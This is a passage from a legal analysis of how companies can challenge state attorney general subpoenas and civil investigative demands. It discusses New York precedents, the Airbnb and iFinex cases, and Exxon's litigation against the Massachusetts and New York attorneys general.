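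La Belle Creole also argued that it did no business in New York. The court answered that a state needs a weaker connection to investigate an outside company than a private plaintiff needs to sue it. The attorney general must have a reasonable basis for believing that the company violated a New York statute, and can use the subpoena to obtain evidence that the company does business there. Newspaper advertisements and order kits were enough of a connection to justify the subpoena. A California technology company that sells to New Yorkers would be unlikely to succeed with the same objection.

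In *Myerson v. Lentini Brothers Moving & Storage Co* (1973), the New York Court of Appeals quashed a subpoena from Bess Myerson, New York City's consumer affairs commissioner, to a household moving company. The subpoena covered 11 categories of records since January 1971, including every contract, bill, payment and damage claim involving a customer in the city. Myerson swore that she had received "numerous complaints". More than 85 percent of them alleged that the final cost was far higher than the spoken estimate, sometimes five times as high.

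But she did not say how many complaints there were, when they had arrived or whether her staff had checked any of them. Without the total, the judges could learn very little from the 85 percent figure. Her staff had also visited the company twice to "audit" its books, but she did not report what they had learned.

The judges held that an agency needs authority, relevance and "some basis for inquisitorial action". It needs less basis for a preliminary inquiry and more for a broad demand, such as one for all of a company's customer records. The judges contrasted Myerson's statement with an earlier case in which a city commission had suspected an insurer of discrimination. That commission could point out that the insurer employed few minority workers despite hiring from a labor market with many.

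The judges also considered *Morton Salt* and *Oklahoma Press* and concluded that neither decision excuses an agency from showing some basis for a subpoena, so official curiosity alone does not justify one in New York. The moving company's victory was limited, however, because Myerson could try again with a better explanation or a narrower subpoena. The court also rejected the company's argument that state regulation of movers displaced the city's consumer law. Federal law can offer stronger protection, as a New York attorney general found when he sought national banks' lending records in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009).

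*Myerson* involved a city agency, and the judges worried especially about abuse by local officials. In *Virag v. Hynes* (1981), the New York Court of Appeals confirmed that the attorney general's office must also provide a factual basis. The subpoena in that case, however, came from a grand jury and sought nearly all business records covering five and a half years from a home for elderly adults. A deputy attorney general had declined to say exactly what the grand jury was investigating, but the court upheld the subpoena because a grand jury is an arm of the court and its subpoenas are presumed valid.

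An office subpoena gets no such presumption. An official issues it and questions the witness without direct judicial supervision, and the witness cannot ask to go straight to a judge if a dispute arises. A witness who breaks off the questioning to seek a ruling may risk prosecution. So when a target challenges an office subpoena as irrelevant, the office must present facts connecting the records to its investigation. The judges added that this requirement is "not very exacting".

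The New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Anheuser-Busch, Inc. v. Abrams* (1988) is the most favorable to the state. Starting in 1985, Attorney General Robert Abrams sent subpoenas and written questions to four brewers, several beer wholesalers and their trade association. The brewers had given each wholesaler an exclusive territory, which prevented other wholesalers from selling the same brand there for less. The companies argued that New York's antitrust law had allowed such arrangements for seventy years, so there was nothing to investigate.

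The court asked only whether the legality of the arrangements was "so well established" as to be "free from doubt", and refused to decide whether they were legal. If the point was arguable, the subpoenas had to stand. The judges found that the older decisions had approved particular contracts without declaring all such contracts lawful. This test is New York's version of *Oklahoma Press*. Under it, unsettled law on a new product makes it harder for the company to argue that an investigation has no proper subject.

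Judge Joseph Bellacosa dissented. He thought the attorney general's power to investigate depended on whether the practice was actually illegal, and called arguable illegality a "tenuous" basis for burdensome demands. He counted 12 times that the legislature had declined to change the law in the attorney general's favor. His view would have protected companies from costly inquiries into conduct that turns out to be lawful, but would have required judges to settle hard legal questions before anyone had gathered the facts.

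The majority also said that the attorney general is presumed to act in good faith. A company that believes an investigation is politically motivated therefore needs evidence, and the official's party or campaign speeches may not be enough. The attorney general still needs the factual basis that *Myerson* and *Virag* require, because the presumption concerns only motive. The companies also objected that Abrams had already sued them in federal court. The antitrust statute expressly provides that a lawsuit does not end the subpoena power, which settles for New York, at least in antitrust cases, a question that remains open in California.

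Lower courts in New York have combined these decisions, asking the office to show its authority to investigate, the relevance of the items and some factual basis, but not probable cause or the details of the investigation. According to *Matter of Schneiderman v Rillen*, the Court of Appeals held in 1978 that a section 63(12) subpoena can be valid without evidence of third-party complaints, but is invalid if it has no factual basis at all.

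The attorney general's office can usually correct a quashed subpoena and reissue it. In *Matter of Roemer v Cuomo*, a New York judge quashed a subpoena in 2008 because the office had not justified asking for material from 1971 to 1984. The office issued a second subpoena that described the material more specifically and requested it only from 1984 onward, and the trial court upheld it.

### Airbnb's short-lived victory

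In the best-known success for a technology company, Airbnb persuaded the Supreme Court in Albany County to quash a subpoena in *Airbnb, Inc. v Schneiderman* (2014). Attorney General Eric Schneiderman was investigating people who rented out apartments through Airbnb. State law requires most apartments to be used as permanent residences, meaning that the same person or family stays for at least 30 days in a row. Schneiderman also suspected that many hosts were not paying hotel and sales taxes, which together came to 14.75 percent in New York City.

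Citing section 63(12), Attorney General Schneiderman demanded that Airbnb produce a spreadsheet of every host in New York State, with names, addresses, dates and prices of stays, payment accounts and total income. He also demanded Airbnb's communications with those hosts about taxes. Airbnb moved to quash the subpoena, and Schneiderman cross-moved to compel.

Judge Gerald Connolly first considered whether the office had a factual basis for the subpoena. An investigator had searched Airbnb's website for whole apartments to rent in New York City for five nights in December 2013 and found more than 1,000. City tax records suggested that few individuals who rented out their homes had registered for the hotel tax, though Airbnb had more than 15,000 hosts in the city. One of Airbnb's founders had said publicly that these hosts earned an average of $21,000 a year. The judge found this evidence sufficient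 and rejected the claim that the state was on a fishing expedition.

The subpoena failed because it did not match the laws behind it:

- The apartment law applied automatically only in cities of at least 325,000 people, but the demand covered the whole state.
- The law concerned stays of less than 30 days, but the demand covered rentals of any length.
- The city's hotel tax exempted people who rented out a room on fewer than three occasions, or for no more than 14 days, in a year. The demand included them.
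- The state sales tax applied to buildings "regularly" used for lodging, but the demand included a host who had used Airbnb once.

Connolly therefore held that the subpoena sought irrelevant material, and on May 13, 2014, he quashed all of it. He could perhaps have narrowed it instead, since CPLR 2304 allows a judge to modify a subpoena. He applied a stricter test than the phrase "utterly irrelevant" suggests, because much of what Schneiderman had requested was plainly relevant. But this is one trial judge's decision, and it rested on mismatches between the subpoena and the statutes that were apparent from their text.

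Airbnb's other arguments all failed. It said that compliance would be burdensome but submitted no sworn statement from an employee explaining why, and the judge noted that its records were presumably electronic. It said that the rental and tax laws were unconstitutionally vague, but the judge found that argument unripe because the state had not yet tried to enforce those laws against any host. It said that the information was confidential, but it had weakened that claim by stating in its privacy policy that it might disclose users' information in response to subpoenas.

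Schneiderman issued a new subpoena the next day (Snyder, 2014, *New York attorney general issues new subpoena in Airbnb case*). It covered only hosts in New York City who rented out their entire apartment for less than 30 days, according to the travel news site Skift. The attorney general's spokesman called the defect in the first subpoena a "narrow technical matter".

A week later the two sides settled. *New York Attorney General, Airbnb reach settlement over user records subpoena* (Huddleston, 2014) reports that Airbnb would hand over the data with a code for each host and without names, email addresses or apartment numbers. For the following year, the office could ask for the identity of any host it decided to investigate. Airbnb also agreed to warn new hosts about the rental and tax laws.

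Airbnb won more privacy for its users by negotiating than the judge had been willing to give them. It kept hosts outside the city out of the investigation and delayed the identification of hosts in the city. But the investigation continued, and by October Schneiderman had used the data to publish a report on more than four years of bookings. The report found that most of the listings were illegal and that one commercial user had made $6.8 million (The Christian Science Monitor's *Airbnb listings in New York are mostly illegal, AG says*).

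### A Martin Act order against a cryptocurrency business

*Matter of James v iFinex Inc* (2020) shows how much less room a target has to resist an investigation when the attorney general's office uses the Martin Act. The Appellate Division's First Department, which covers Manhattan and the Bronx, decided the case. iFinex ran Bitfinex, a virtual currency exchange, and the same small group of people ran Tether, which issued the currency tether. Tether had told the public that it held one US dollar for every tether in circulation.

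The attorney general's office began investigating in November 2018 because it doubted that the companies had enough cash to redeem the currency. It sent subpoenas under the Martin Act and section 63(12), and the companies produced some of the documents. Early in 2019, after Letitia James had become attorney general, the office learned that a payment firm had been withholding nearly $1 billion of iFinex's money since mid-2018. Tether had sent iFinex $625 million and was about to extend it a $900 million line of credit. The companies completed the credit deal despite the office's concerns and disclosed this only afterward.

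James then used section 354. On April 24, 2019, a judge who had not heard from the companies ordered them to produce documents, barred further claims on Tether's dollar reserves and forbade them to destroy evidence. The companies asked the judge to cancel the order, but he narrowed only the bar on claims. They then moved to dismiss the case, arguing that tether was neither a security nor a commodity, that they had too little connection to New York and that the state had not served the order properly.

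The First Department rejected each argument. It held that there was no lawsuit to dismiss because the court's role ended once it had issued the order and ruled on the request to change it. It also held that Tether fell within the act's broad definition of a commodity, and that the companies had connections to New York because they had accepted customers there, used its banks and had an executive who worked there until at least early 2018. The judges cited *La Belle Creole* and said that an investigation requires "a far lighter showing" than a lawsuit.

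The argument about service that won Rocklite its case in California failed in New York. James had sent the order to the companies' lawyer by hand, email and overnight delivery. The First Department accepted this method because the trial judge had authorized it and the companies already knew of the investigation and were cooperating. It also agreed that the companies had waived the objection by leaving it out of their first motion.

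Airbnb could withhold everything while a judge compared its subpoena with the statutes, but iFinex faced a court order before it could object, and disobeying that order would have been contempt. James had a stronger reason to act quickly because customers' money might have disappeared during a long dispute. The office would have less reason to ask for a freeze if it were investigating past statements to investors and no assets were at risk.

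### The contempt fines against Donald Trump

In James's investigation of the Trump Organization's finances, Donald Trump and two of his children moved to quash her subpoenas. Judge Arthur Engoron denied the motion and granted James's cross-motion to compel. The Trumps argued on appeal that a related criminal investigation made the civil subpoenas improper. The First Department disagreed in May 2022, finding no evidence that the subpoenas undermined the Trumps' privilege against self-incrimination, according to New York Appellate Digest (2022).

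By then Trump was in contempt over documents. In December 2021, James had subpoenaed records about his personal finances and several properties, and on March 31, 2022, he responded that he had nothing to produce. Engoron concluded that Trump's lawyers had not adequately explained how they had searched, and on April 25 he began fining Trump $10,000 a day. CBS News reported that the total had reached $110,000 when the lawyers first filed explanations of their search. Engoron later lifted the contempt finding and capped the fine at that amount, according to Law & Crime's *Judge Purges Contempt Order Against Donald Trump in New York Fraud Investigation*.

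The First Department unanimously upheld the contempt order in *Matter of People v Trump* (2023). It treated the $10,000 daily fine as a way to make Trump obey the judge's order to comply with the subpoena. Because he had disobeyed that order, and not only the subpoena, the fine was not limited to the $50 in CPLR 2308(b). A company that says it has no relevant records should expect to explain whose files it searched and how, which may be difficult if its employees' messages are spread across many systems.

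### Narrowing a subpoena to protect association

A subpoena that passes the ordinary test can still violate the First Amendment. In *Matter of Evergreen Association, Inc. v. Schneiderman* (2017), the attorney general was investigating whether a group that ran anti-abortion pregnancy centers in New York City was practicing medicine without a license. The Appellate Division's Second Department, which covers Brooklyn, Queens and nearby counties, found that he had enough of a factual basis to investigate, but held that the demand intruded too far on the group's protected associations and had to be narrower. When a demand threatens freedom of association, it must be reasonably related to the inquiry, and the state must also tailor it to a sufficiently important interest.

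Under *Evergreen*, a target has a ground for narrowing a subpoena even when the state can show authority, relevance and a factual basis. The argument is strongest for the names of donors, members and political allies. It would be much weaker for a company's sales data or engineering records, which reveal little about anyone's beliefs.

Judges can also protect such information with redactions. In January 2023 a New York court upheld a subpoena to VDARE, a nonprofit publisher opposed to immigration, as a proper use of the attorney general's power over charities. The judge ordered VDARE to produce its documents again with only the redactions the court had outlined. The dispute later returned to court on a motion for contempt.

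### New York and California compared

Section 63(12) has no rule like California's against divulging confidential business information. A target in New York therefore has more reason to obtain a written confidentiality agreement or ask a judge for protective conditions before producing anything.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Law section 63(12), General Business Law section 349 and the Martin Act | Government Code sections 11180 to 11191, plus a separate power over charities |
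| Who goes to court first | Either side: the target can move to quash, or the state can move to compel | Normally the state, by petition; an order under the charity power can be challenged directly |
| Test | Authority, reasonable relation to the inquiry and some factual basis | Authority, a demand that is not too indefinite and reasonable relevance |
| Penalty for refusal | Up to $50 in costs and a $50 penalty, then contempt after a court order; possible misdemeanor under the Martin Act | None until a court orders compliance, then contempt |
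| Confidentiality | Secrecy rule in the Martin Act; otherwise mainly agreements and court-ordered conditions | Officers who divulge confidential business information commit a misdemeanor, with exceptions for court use and sharing with other agencies |

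## Exxon's suits against the Massachusetts and New York attorneys general

Exxon Mobil spent nearly six years in court trying to stop two attorneys general from investigating what it had told the public about climate change. It filed in a Massachusetts state court and a Texas federal court, and the Texas judge later transferred the case before him to New York. Exxon raised most of the objections available to a large company when another state demands its internal records, and the courts rejected almost all of them.

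### The two demands and the press conference

In 2015 journalists published internal Exxon documents that seemed to show the company had known long before the public that fossil fuels were warming the planet, and had tried to undermine the evidence. That November, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, sent Exxon a subpoena under section 63(12), the Martin Act and the state's consumer protection law. He wanted its research, internal deliberations and marketing on climate change since 1977, as the federal judge Valerie Caproni recounted in *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Healey* (2018).

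Exxon cooperated with New York at first, and by November 2016 it had produced more than 1.4 million pages. Schneiderman asked a state judge, Barry Ostrager, to make Exxon produce more, and Ostrager set a deadline. New York also subpoenaed Exxon's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. Exxon and the auditor argued that communications between accountants and their clients were privileged, but Ostrager rejected that claim.

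On March 29, 2016, a coalition of attorneys general called AGs United for Clean Power held a press conference in New York with former Vice President Al Gore. Schneiderman told reporters that the First Amendment does not give anyone the right to commit fraud. Maura Healey, the Massachusetts attorney general, announced that she was also investigating Exxon. She described a "troubling disconnect" between what the company knew and what it had told investors and the public, and said fossil fuel companies that deceived people "should be, must be, held accountable".

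According to Exxon, the attorneys general had met privately beforehand with two climate activists. One was Matthew Pawa, a lawyer who had sued Exxon over global warming. When a reporter wanted to know whether Pawa had attended, Schneiderman's office asked Pawa not to confirm it.

Healey issued her CID three weeks later, on April 19. It covered material going back to January 1976, including a 1982 paper on the greenhouse effect by Exxon's researchers and anything concerning public statements on climate since 2012 by Rex Tillerson, then the chief executive. She also wanted Exxon's communications with other energy companies and with conservative policy groups. One of those groups, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2016), filed a copy of the CID in its own case. The copy shows that the state addressed it to Exxon's registered agent in Boston, which accepts legal papers for the company, and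 that Exxon's witnesses were to testify in Boston that June.

Claude Walker, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands, had also subpoenaed Exxon. He withdrew the subpoena after the company sued him in a Texas state court, but Healey and Schneiderman kept theirs.

### The Texas judge's order for discovery

On June 15, 2016, Exxon sued Healey in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, and asked the judge to block enforcement of the CID. Exxon argued that the CID violated its rights to free speech and due process and its protection against unreasonable searches. The next day, Exxon asked the Massachusetts Superior Court to set the CID aside, and to put that request on hold until the federal case ended.

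Healey asked the Texas court to dismiss the suit, partly on the ground of *Younger* abstention, a rule that federal courts generally stay out of a dispute a state court is already handling. The rule has an exception for officials who act in bad faith. On October 13, Judge Ed Kinkeade ordered the two sides to exchange evidence on whether the exception applied, although Exxon had not asked him to. He was troubled by the private meeting and by the "anticipatory nature" of Healey's remarks about what her investigation would find. He wrote that Exxon's allegations, "if true, may constitute bad faith".

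Kinkeade had not made a finding on bad faith, but four days later the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which was in litigation with Walker over a similar demand, told a court in Washington, D.C., that he had determined that Healey's role in the coalition suggested bad faith.

Kinkeade let Exxon add Schneiderman to the case and scheduled Healey to testify on December 13. Her lawyers tried to have the discovery orders canceled, complaining in *Attorney General Healey's Reply in Support of Her Motion* (2016) that the orders had set off costly disputes. She also asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene, without success. The day before she was due to testify, Kinkeade canceled the deposition in a one-sentence order (2016) that gave no reason. That week he suspended the rest of discovery and asked for arguments on whether a Texas court had personal jurisdiction over the two attorneys general. In March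 2017 he transferred the case to the federal court for the Southern District of New York, which neither side had proposed.

### Exxon's objections in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts case moved faster. Judge Heidi Brieger of the Superior Court ordered Exxon to comply in January 2017, and the Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, affirmed her order in April 2018. Justice Cypher wrote the opinion, *Exxon Mobil Corporation vs. Attorney General* (2018).

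Exxon's main argument was that Massachusetts courts had no personal jurisdiction over it. Exxon is incorporated in New Jersey and based in Texas, so a Massachusetts court could act only if the dispute was connected to something the company did in Massachusetts. Exxon said it did nothing there related to any suit. The justices replied that there was no suit yet, only an investigation, so they would compare Exxon's activities in the state with the main subjects of the inquiry.

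The justices decided the point on the basis of gasoline sales. More than 300 Exxon and Mobil stations in Massachusetts operated under a 15-year contract with a local company, which paid Exxon a monthly fee that depended partly on how much fuel the stations sold. The contract let Exxon review and approve the stations' advertising "in its sole discretion". Exxon denied controlling the advertising, but the justices held that it did, and that through this control it communicated directly with Massachusetts consumers. Exxon had also created print and radio advertisements specifically for the state, and its website directed drivers to the nearest station.

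Under Massachusetts's consumer protection law, an advertisement can be deceptive because it leaves out an important fact. The justices reasoned that Healey had to find out what Exxon knew about climate change before she could tell whether it had left that out. They held that this connected the whole demand, including the 40 years of climate research, to the gas stations, so they did not need to decide whether Exxon's dealings with Massachusetts investors would have been enough.

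Exxon also objected that the CID was too broad, because Healey wanted records from 1976 even though the state had only four years to sue over a violation. The justices answered that an old document can still show what a company knows today. In Massachusetts, a CID is too burdensome only if it would "seriously interfere" with the target's operations, and Brieger had inferred that Exxon could manage the burden because it had already produced similar records for New York. Under this reasoning, a company that produces records for one state weakens its objection to a similar demand from another.

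Exxon also argued that Healey's stated reasons were a pretext. To investigate a company, a Massachusetts attorney general need only believe that it has violated the law, as long as she does not act arbitrarily or exceed her powers. The justices held that Healey's concern about misleading statements to consumers was enough. They did not consider whether she also had political reasons, and an investigator with mixed motives would probably succeed under this test.

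Exxon tried to have Healey's entire office removed from the investigation, arguing that she had prejudged it at the press conference. Brieger had found no "actionable bias" in the remarks, and the justices upheld her finding. In their view, an elected official can reasonably tell her constituents what she is investigating and why. They also refused to pause the state case for a federal suit that Exxon had filed one day earlier. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Exxon's appeal in January 2019.

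### Public statements as proof of bad faith

Caproni, who took over the federal case after the transfer, gave the fullest consideration to Exxon's argument that the states were punishing it for its views on climate change. She dismissed the case on March 29, 2018, two weeks before the Massachusetts high court ruled. She agreed with Exxon that the case was ripe, because judges in both states had by then ordered the company to comply and it could face contempt if it refused. Ripeness is harder to show for a target that sues before any such order, though First Choice has since won the right to bring one such suit.

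Caproni held that Exxon had to allege facts that plausibly showed the attorneys general were retaliating against it and did not honestly believe it might have broken the law. She read the whole transcript of the press conference and concluded that Exxon had quoted it selectively. Asked about the investigation, Schneiderman had said, "We're not prejudging anything." He clearly regarded climate change as a settled fact and favored certain policies, but in her view he could do so and still suspect Exxon of fraud. The relevant question was whether he thought the company had said one thing in public while knowing another.

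This reasoning creates a problem for any target that relies on an official's public accusations. Exxon said that the attorneys general had decided it was guilty before they saw the evidence. But an official who publicly accuses a company of deception appears to believe the accusation, and Caproni took Healey's "troubling disconnect" remark as a sign of sincere suspicion. Evidence of prejudgment therefore weakened Exxon's claim that the investigation was a sham. Statements attacking a target's opinions themselves, without suggesting that it had lied, would help the target more.

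Exxon also tried to prove motive through the activists. It described a 2012 meeting in La Jolla, California, where they allegedly planned to use litigation to obtain the company's documents. At another meeting, in January 2016, they discussed which legal actions had the best prospects for "creating scandal". Caproni noted that Exxon did not claim that either attorney general's office had attended those meetings. The activists might have believed that Exxon had committed fraud, and listening to their presentations did not show that the attorneys general shared an improper aim. She asked whether a maker of opioid painkillers could block an investigation because a prosecutor had said that the public should have accurate information about the drugs' risks.

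Kinkeade and Caproni drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same remarks, partly because he was deciding whether to look for evidence, while she was deciding whether the complaint described a plausible case. Neither heard from a witness. Her approach makes it hard for a target to prove an official's motive, because the best evidence is likely to be in private messages that the target can obtain only if its case survives. The target can still point to the weakness of the investigation, and Caproni accepted that a flimsy legal justification makes an improper motive more likely. Some later retaliation claims against attorneys general have succeeded. Her assessment of motive is the view of one trial judge, and the appeals court never reviewed it.

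### Why the state ruling closed the federal case

Caproni's second reason for dismissing the claims against Healey was that Exxon had already lost in Massachusetts. Preclusion prevents a party from litigating the same dispute twice. Under issue preclusion, one court's finding on a point binds the parties in later cases. Under claim preclusion, also called *res judicata*, a final judgment bars every claim that arises from the same events, including claims the loser could have raised but didn't. A federal court must give a state judgment the same effect the state's own courts would.

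Caproni held that issue preclusion did not apply to Exxon because the burdens of proof differed. A target that asks a Massachusetts judge to set aside a CID carries a heavy burden, while in a federal civil rights suit Exxon would only have had to show that its version was more likely true than not. But she held that claim preclusion did apply, because the parties were the same, both cases concerned the same CID and press conference, and Brieger had issued a reasoned final decision that Exxon could appeal. Caproni found no earlier decision on whether a ruling that enforces a CID precludes later claims.

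In *Exxon Mobil v. Healey* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld this part of her decision. Exxon pointed to a footnote in which Brieger declined to address its free speech argument "at this time" because the First Amendment does not protect deceptive advertising. The appeals judges replied that Brieger could not have upheld the CID without rejecting the claim that Healey had an improper motive. Exxon also argued that the Massachusetts proceeding was too limited to count. But it had asked Brieger to disqualify Healey, which went well beyond an ordinary request to cancel a subpoena, and had told her that its two cases sought the same relief.

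After this ruling, a company that receives a Massachusetts CID has few options. If it refuses and waits, it can lose objections, as the subcontractor in the protective-gear case did. If it files a motion in the Superior Court and loses, it cannot start again in federal court. It can still assert its federal constitutional rights, but only before the state judge and under the heavier burden. Caproni blamed Exxon for splitting its claims between two courts. That criticism is partly fair, because Exxon could have raised all of its claims in Massachusetts, but it had also asked the state court to wait for the federal one. The result could differ in a state with narrower preclusion rules.

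The Second Circuit held that Exxon's claims against New York were moot, meaning that no live dispute remained for a federal court to decide. New York had finished its investigation, sued Exxon and lost. A federal court cannot award damages against a state official sued in an official capacity, so Exxon could seek only an order governing future conduct, and there was no investigation left to stop. Exxon said it still wanted its documents back, but New York had already agreed in the state lawsuit to return or destroy the confidential ones.

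Exxon then asked the judges to at least vacate Caproni's ruling in favor of New York, since no appeals court would now review it. They refused because Exxon was partly responsible for ending the dispute. It had stopped agreeing to extend New York's deadline for suing and had pressed for an early trial. The judges did not criticize this strategy, but said its consequences had been obvious.

### What the investigations produced

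New York's theory changed during the investigation. Schneiderman's first subpoena focused on what Exxon had known about climate science. By late 2016 his office was also asking whether the company had overstated the value of oil and gas reserves that stricter regulation might make too expensive to extract. When the state sued, it accused Exxon of deceiving investors about the risks that climate regulation posed to its business.

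Ostrager, who had earlier required Exxon to comply with the investigation, ruled for the company in the resulting case on December 10, 2019, after a 12-day trial. According to the Second Circuit, the state had spent three and a half years on its investigation and pretrial discovery, during which Exxon produced millions of pages and dozens of witnesses. Ostrager found that the state had not proved any material misstatement or omission that misled a reasonable investor. The attorney general's office had said it would call investors who had been misled, but no investor testified to having been misled. Letitia James, by then the attorney general, did not appeal.

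Healey sued Exxon on October 24, 2019, the third day of testimony in the New York trial, accusing it of misleading consumers and investors. Exxon moved the case to federal court, but it returned to state court, where Exxon again argued that the state was trying to silence it. Judge Karen Green rejected that argument in June 2021, writing that many statements in the complaint were plainly unprotected, according to Insurance Journal (2021). In May 2022, the Supreme Judicial Court agreed that Exxon could not get the suit dismissed under the state's anti-SLAPP law, which is meant to stop lawsuits that punish people for public participation, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*.

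The two sides also disagreed about how much the earlier litigation had settled. After the Second Circuit's ruling, Exxon's law firm, Paul, Weiss (2022), told the Massachusetts judge that a dispute over a CID issued more than three years before the state's lawsuit could not bar Exxon's defenses to that lawsuit. The argument has some force because a judge who enforces a CID decides only that the state may investigate.

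The Massachusetts case was still pending in October 2026, seven years after Healey filed it. Exxon had asked for a protective order to limit further discovery. In April the state opposed the request by disclosing some of what it had found, including the deposition of Joseph Weissman, an Exxon scientist who had worked on making fuel from algae. Asked whether a statement about that work in a company press release was misleading, Weissman called it "patently false" and said he had told the company so, according to Aaron Regunberg's *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (2026), a commentary hostile to Exxon. Nicholas Kusnetz's *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (2026) reported that the state's filings also revealed new details of the company's internal deliberations.

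The state took Weissman's deposition during the lawsuit, so that evidence came from ordinary discovery, not the CID. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon, Massachusetts Clash Over Climate Damages, Public Records* (2026) reported that Exxon was suing Massachusetts for allegedly mishandling the company's request for records on whether the state had followed its own climate law.

### What Exxon gained by fighting

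Exxon mainly gained time from the suits. Healey agreed not to enforce the CID while the litigation continued, so almost two years after she issued it, Exxon still had not been forced to produce anything. She did not sue until nine months after the U.S. Supreme Court turned down Exxon's appeal. Exxon also got Walker to withdraw his subpoena, and came within a day of questioning Healey under oath.

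Exxon helped create two precedents that favor attorneys general. The Massachusetts ruling lets them demand decades of research from a company based elsewhere, and the Second Circuit's ruling makes it harder to take a dispute to federal court after losing in state court. Exxon's clearest victory came at trial in New York, where it had produced most of what the state wanted and then pushed for an early trial. The federal suit did not contribute to that victory. The result does not prove that cooperation is the better strategy, because New York and Massachusetts brought different claims.

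### Reaching a company in another state

The Massachusetts ruling allows an attorney general to demand records from an out-of-state company if the company does business in the state and the inquiry is connected to that business. It does not matter where the company keeps the records or where its employees did the work. New York's courts had taken a similar approach in *La Belle Creole*, the duty-free liquor case.

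The second condition is more disputed. Exxon relied on *Bristol-Myers Squibb Co. v. Superior Court* (2017), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that California courts could not hear nonresidents' claims against a drug company when those claims had no link to California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Exxon, arguing that the Constitution requires a "substantial connection" between the company's activities in a state and the subject of the demand. The Chamber complained that Brieger had never asked whether such a connection existed.

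The Supreme Judicial Court distinguished *Bristol-Myers* because Healey was acting for Massachusetts residents over possible violations in Massachusetts. Still, the court accepted a loose connection between Exxon's research and the state. Exxon's scientists did not do their research for Massachusetts gas stations, and the same reasoning could apply in every state to nearly any company that advertises nationally. But if a state could demand only records created there, it could rarely find out whether an outside company had deceived its residents.

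A manufacturer that sells only through independent dealers could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it, because it lacks the control over advertising in the state that Exxon had by contract. A company that sells online subscriptions has no local stations, but it deals directly with customers in the state, which is arguably a closer connection than Exxon had. An attorney general would have more trouble demanding records about a product that a company had never sold or promoted there.

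A company that contests a court's jurisdiction may also have to disclose information about its sales and contracts before the court will rule on its objection. In the Massachusetts protective-gear case, decided in 2023, the judge allowed the attorney general to collect evidence about the contract and the subcontractor's connections with the state before ruling on a remaining objection to jurisdiction, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

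If the company still refuses, the attorney general would normally go to a court in their own state. Massachusetts law sends disputes over these CIDs to its Superior Court, and the justices found it "somewhat remarkabl[e]" that Exxon doubted whether Massachusetts judges were best placed to handle them. Being held in contempt by that court is a serious threat to a company like Exxon, which has a registered agent and continuing business in the state.

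Enforcement is less certain against a company with no office, agent or assets in the state. A judge there could still order the company to comply if it had enough customers in the state, but might have no practical way to enforce the order. The attorney general would then probably need help from a court in the company's home state. Exxon's cases did not test this, but it could matter for demands such as the subpoena that Alabama's attorney general sent to a California company in 2026.

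A company that sues another state's attorney general in its home state must show that the courts there have jurisdiction over the attorney general, just as an attorney general must show jurisdiction over an out-of-state company. Exxon never got a ruling that Texas courts had jurisdiction over Healey. Caproni held that a New York court did, but only because Healey had attended the March 2016 meeting in New York where, according to Exxon, the attorneys general formed their conspiracy. If Healey had stayed in Boston and sent the CID from there, Exxon would have had a much weaker basis for suing her outside Massachusetts.

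## When a company may challenge a state subpoena in federal court

A company that sues an attorney general in federal court must show that the subpoena has already harmed it or is about to. For most of the past sixty years, federal judges held that a non-self-executing subpoena, which carries no penalty until a court orders compliance, harms nobody before then. They dismissed suits by Google and Twitter on that basis. Media Matters then won an injunction by showing that a Texas investigation had changed what it published. In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in First Choice's case, which involved the New Jersey pregnancy counseling group, that some demands cause harm as soon as the state issues them.

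### Why targets want a federal court

Under the *Morton Salt* test, a state judge has little reason to ask why an attorney general chose a particular target. In a federal retaliation suit, the official's motive is the main question, and if the case survives long enough, the company can demand evidence about that motive, as Exxon briefly did in Texas. Companies also hope for a judge who does not see the attorney general's lawyers regularly. *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes federal court as potentially "more receptive to objections and less known to the enforcer". In California, a federal suit may also be the only way to get an early ruling.

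A company usually brings this kind of challenge under section 1983 of Title 42 of the United States Code, which Congress passed in 1871 to protect people from abuses by state officials. The law lets a person or company sue anyone who uses state authority to violate their federal rights. The company sues the attorney general rather than the state, because states are generally immune from suit in federal court, but a judge can order state officials to stop violating federal law.

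The company then usually asks for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the subpoena while the case continues. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, how much the injunction would harm the state, and the public interest. A company that wins its case can ask the court to order the state to pay the company's legal fees. If the company has won only a preliminary injunction, the attorney general may be able to avoid paying those fees by withdrawing the subpoena, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) that a preliminary injunction does not entitle a plaintiff to fees if the case then becomes moot.

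Section 1983 covers only federal rights, and under *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman* (1984) a federal court cannot order state officials to obey state law. Eli Lilly's argument that Michigan's consumer protection statute exempted it would therefore have failed in federal court. Airbnb's complaint that its subpoena did not match New York's rental and tax laws would have failed there for the same reason. A company with a good state-law objection is usually better off in state court.

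Timing is the other difficulty. If a company sues before the state goes to court, the federal judge may find no injury yet. If it waits for a state judge to order compliance, *Younger* abstention or preclusion can keep it out of federal court, as preclusion did with Exxon's claims against Massachusetts. Even a company that sues first can lose its federal claims if a state court rules while the federal case is pending. When New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed the gunmaker Smith & Wesson about its advertising, the company sued in federal court before the state went to court. A state judge then ordered it to comply while the federal case was pending. In 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that the state ruling barred the federal claims.

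### The rule from *Reisman v. Caplin*

The Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes. A plaintiff must have standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court order could remedy. The dispute must also be ripe, meaning developed far enough for a judge to decide. In subpoena cases, both requirements usually depend on whether the target has been harmed yet.

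The older answer comes from *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964), a U.S. Supreme Court case about an Internal Revenue Service summons. The summons ordered an accounting firm to produce its papers on a couple's taxes. The couple's lawyers had hired the accountants to help with the couple's case. They considered the papers confidential and sued to stop the firm from handing them over.

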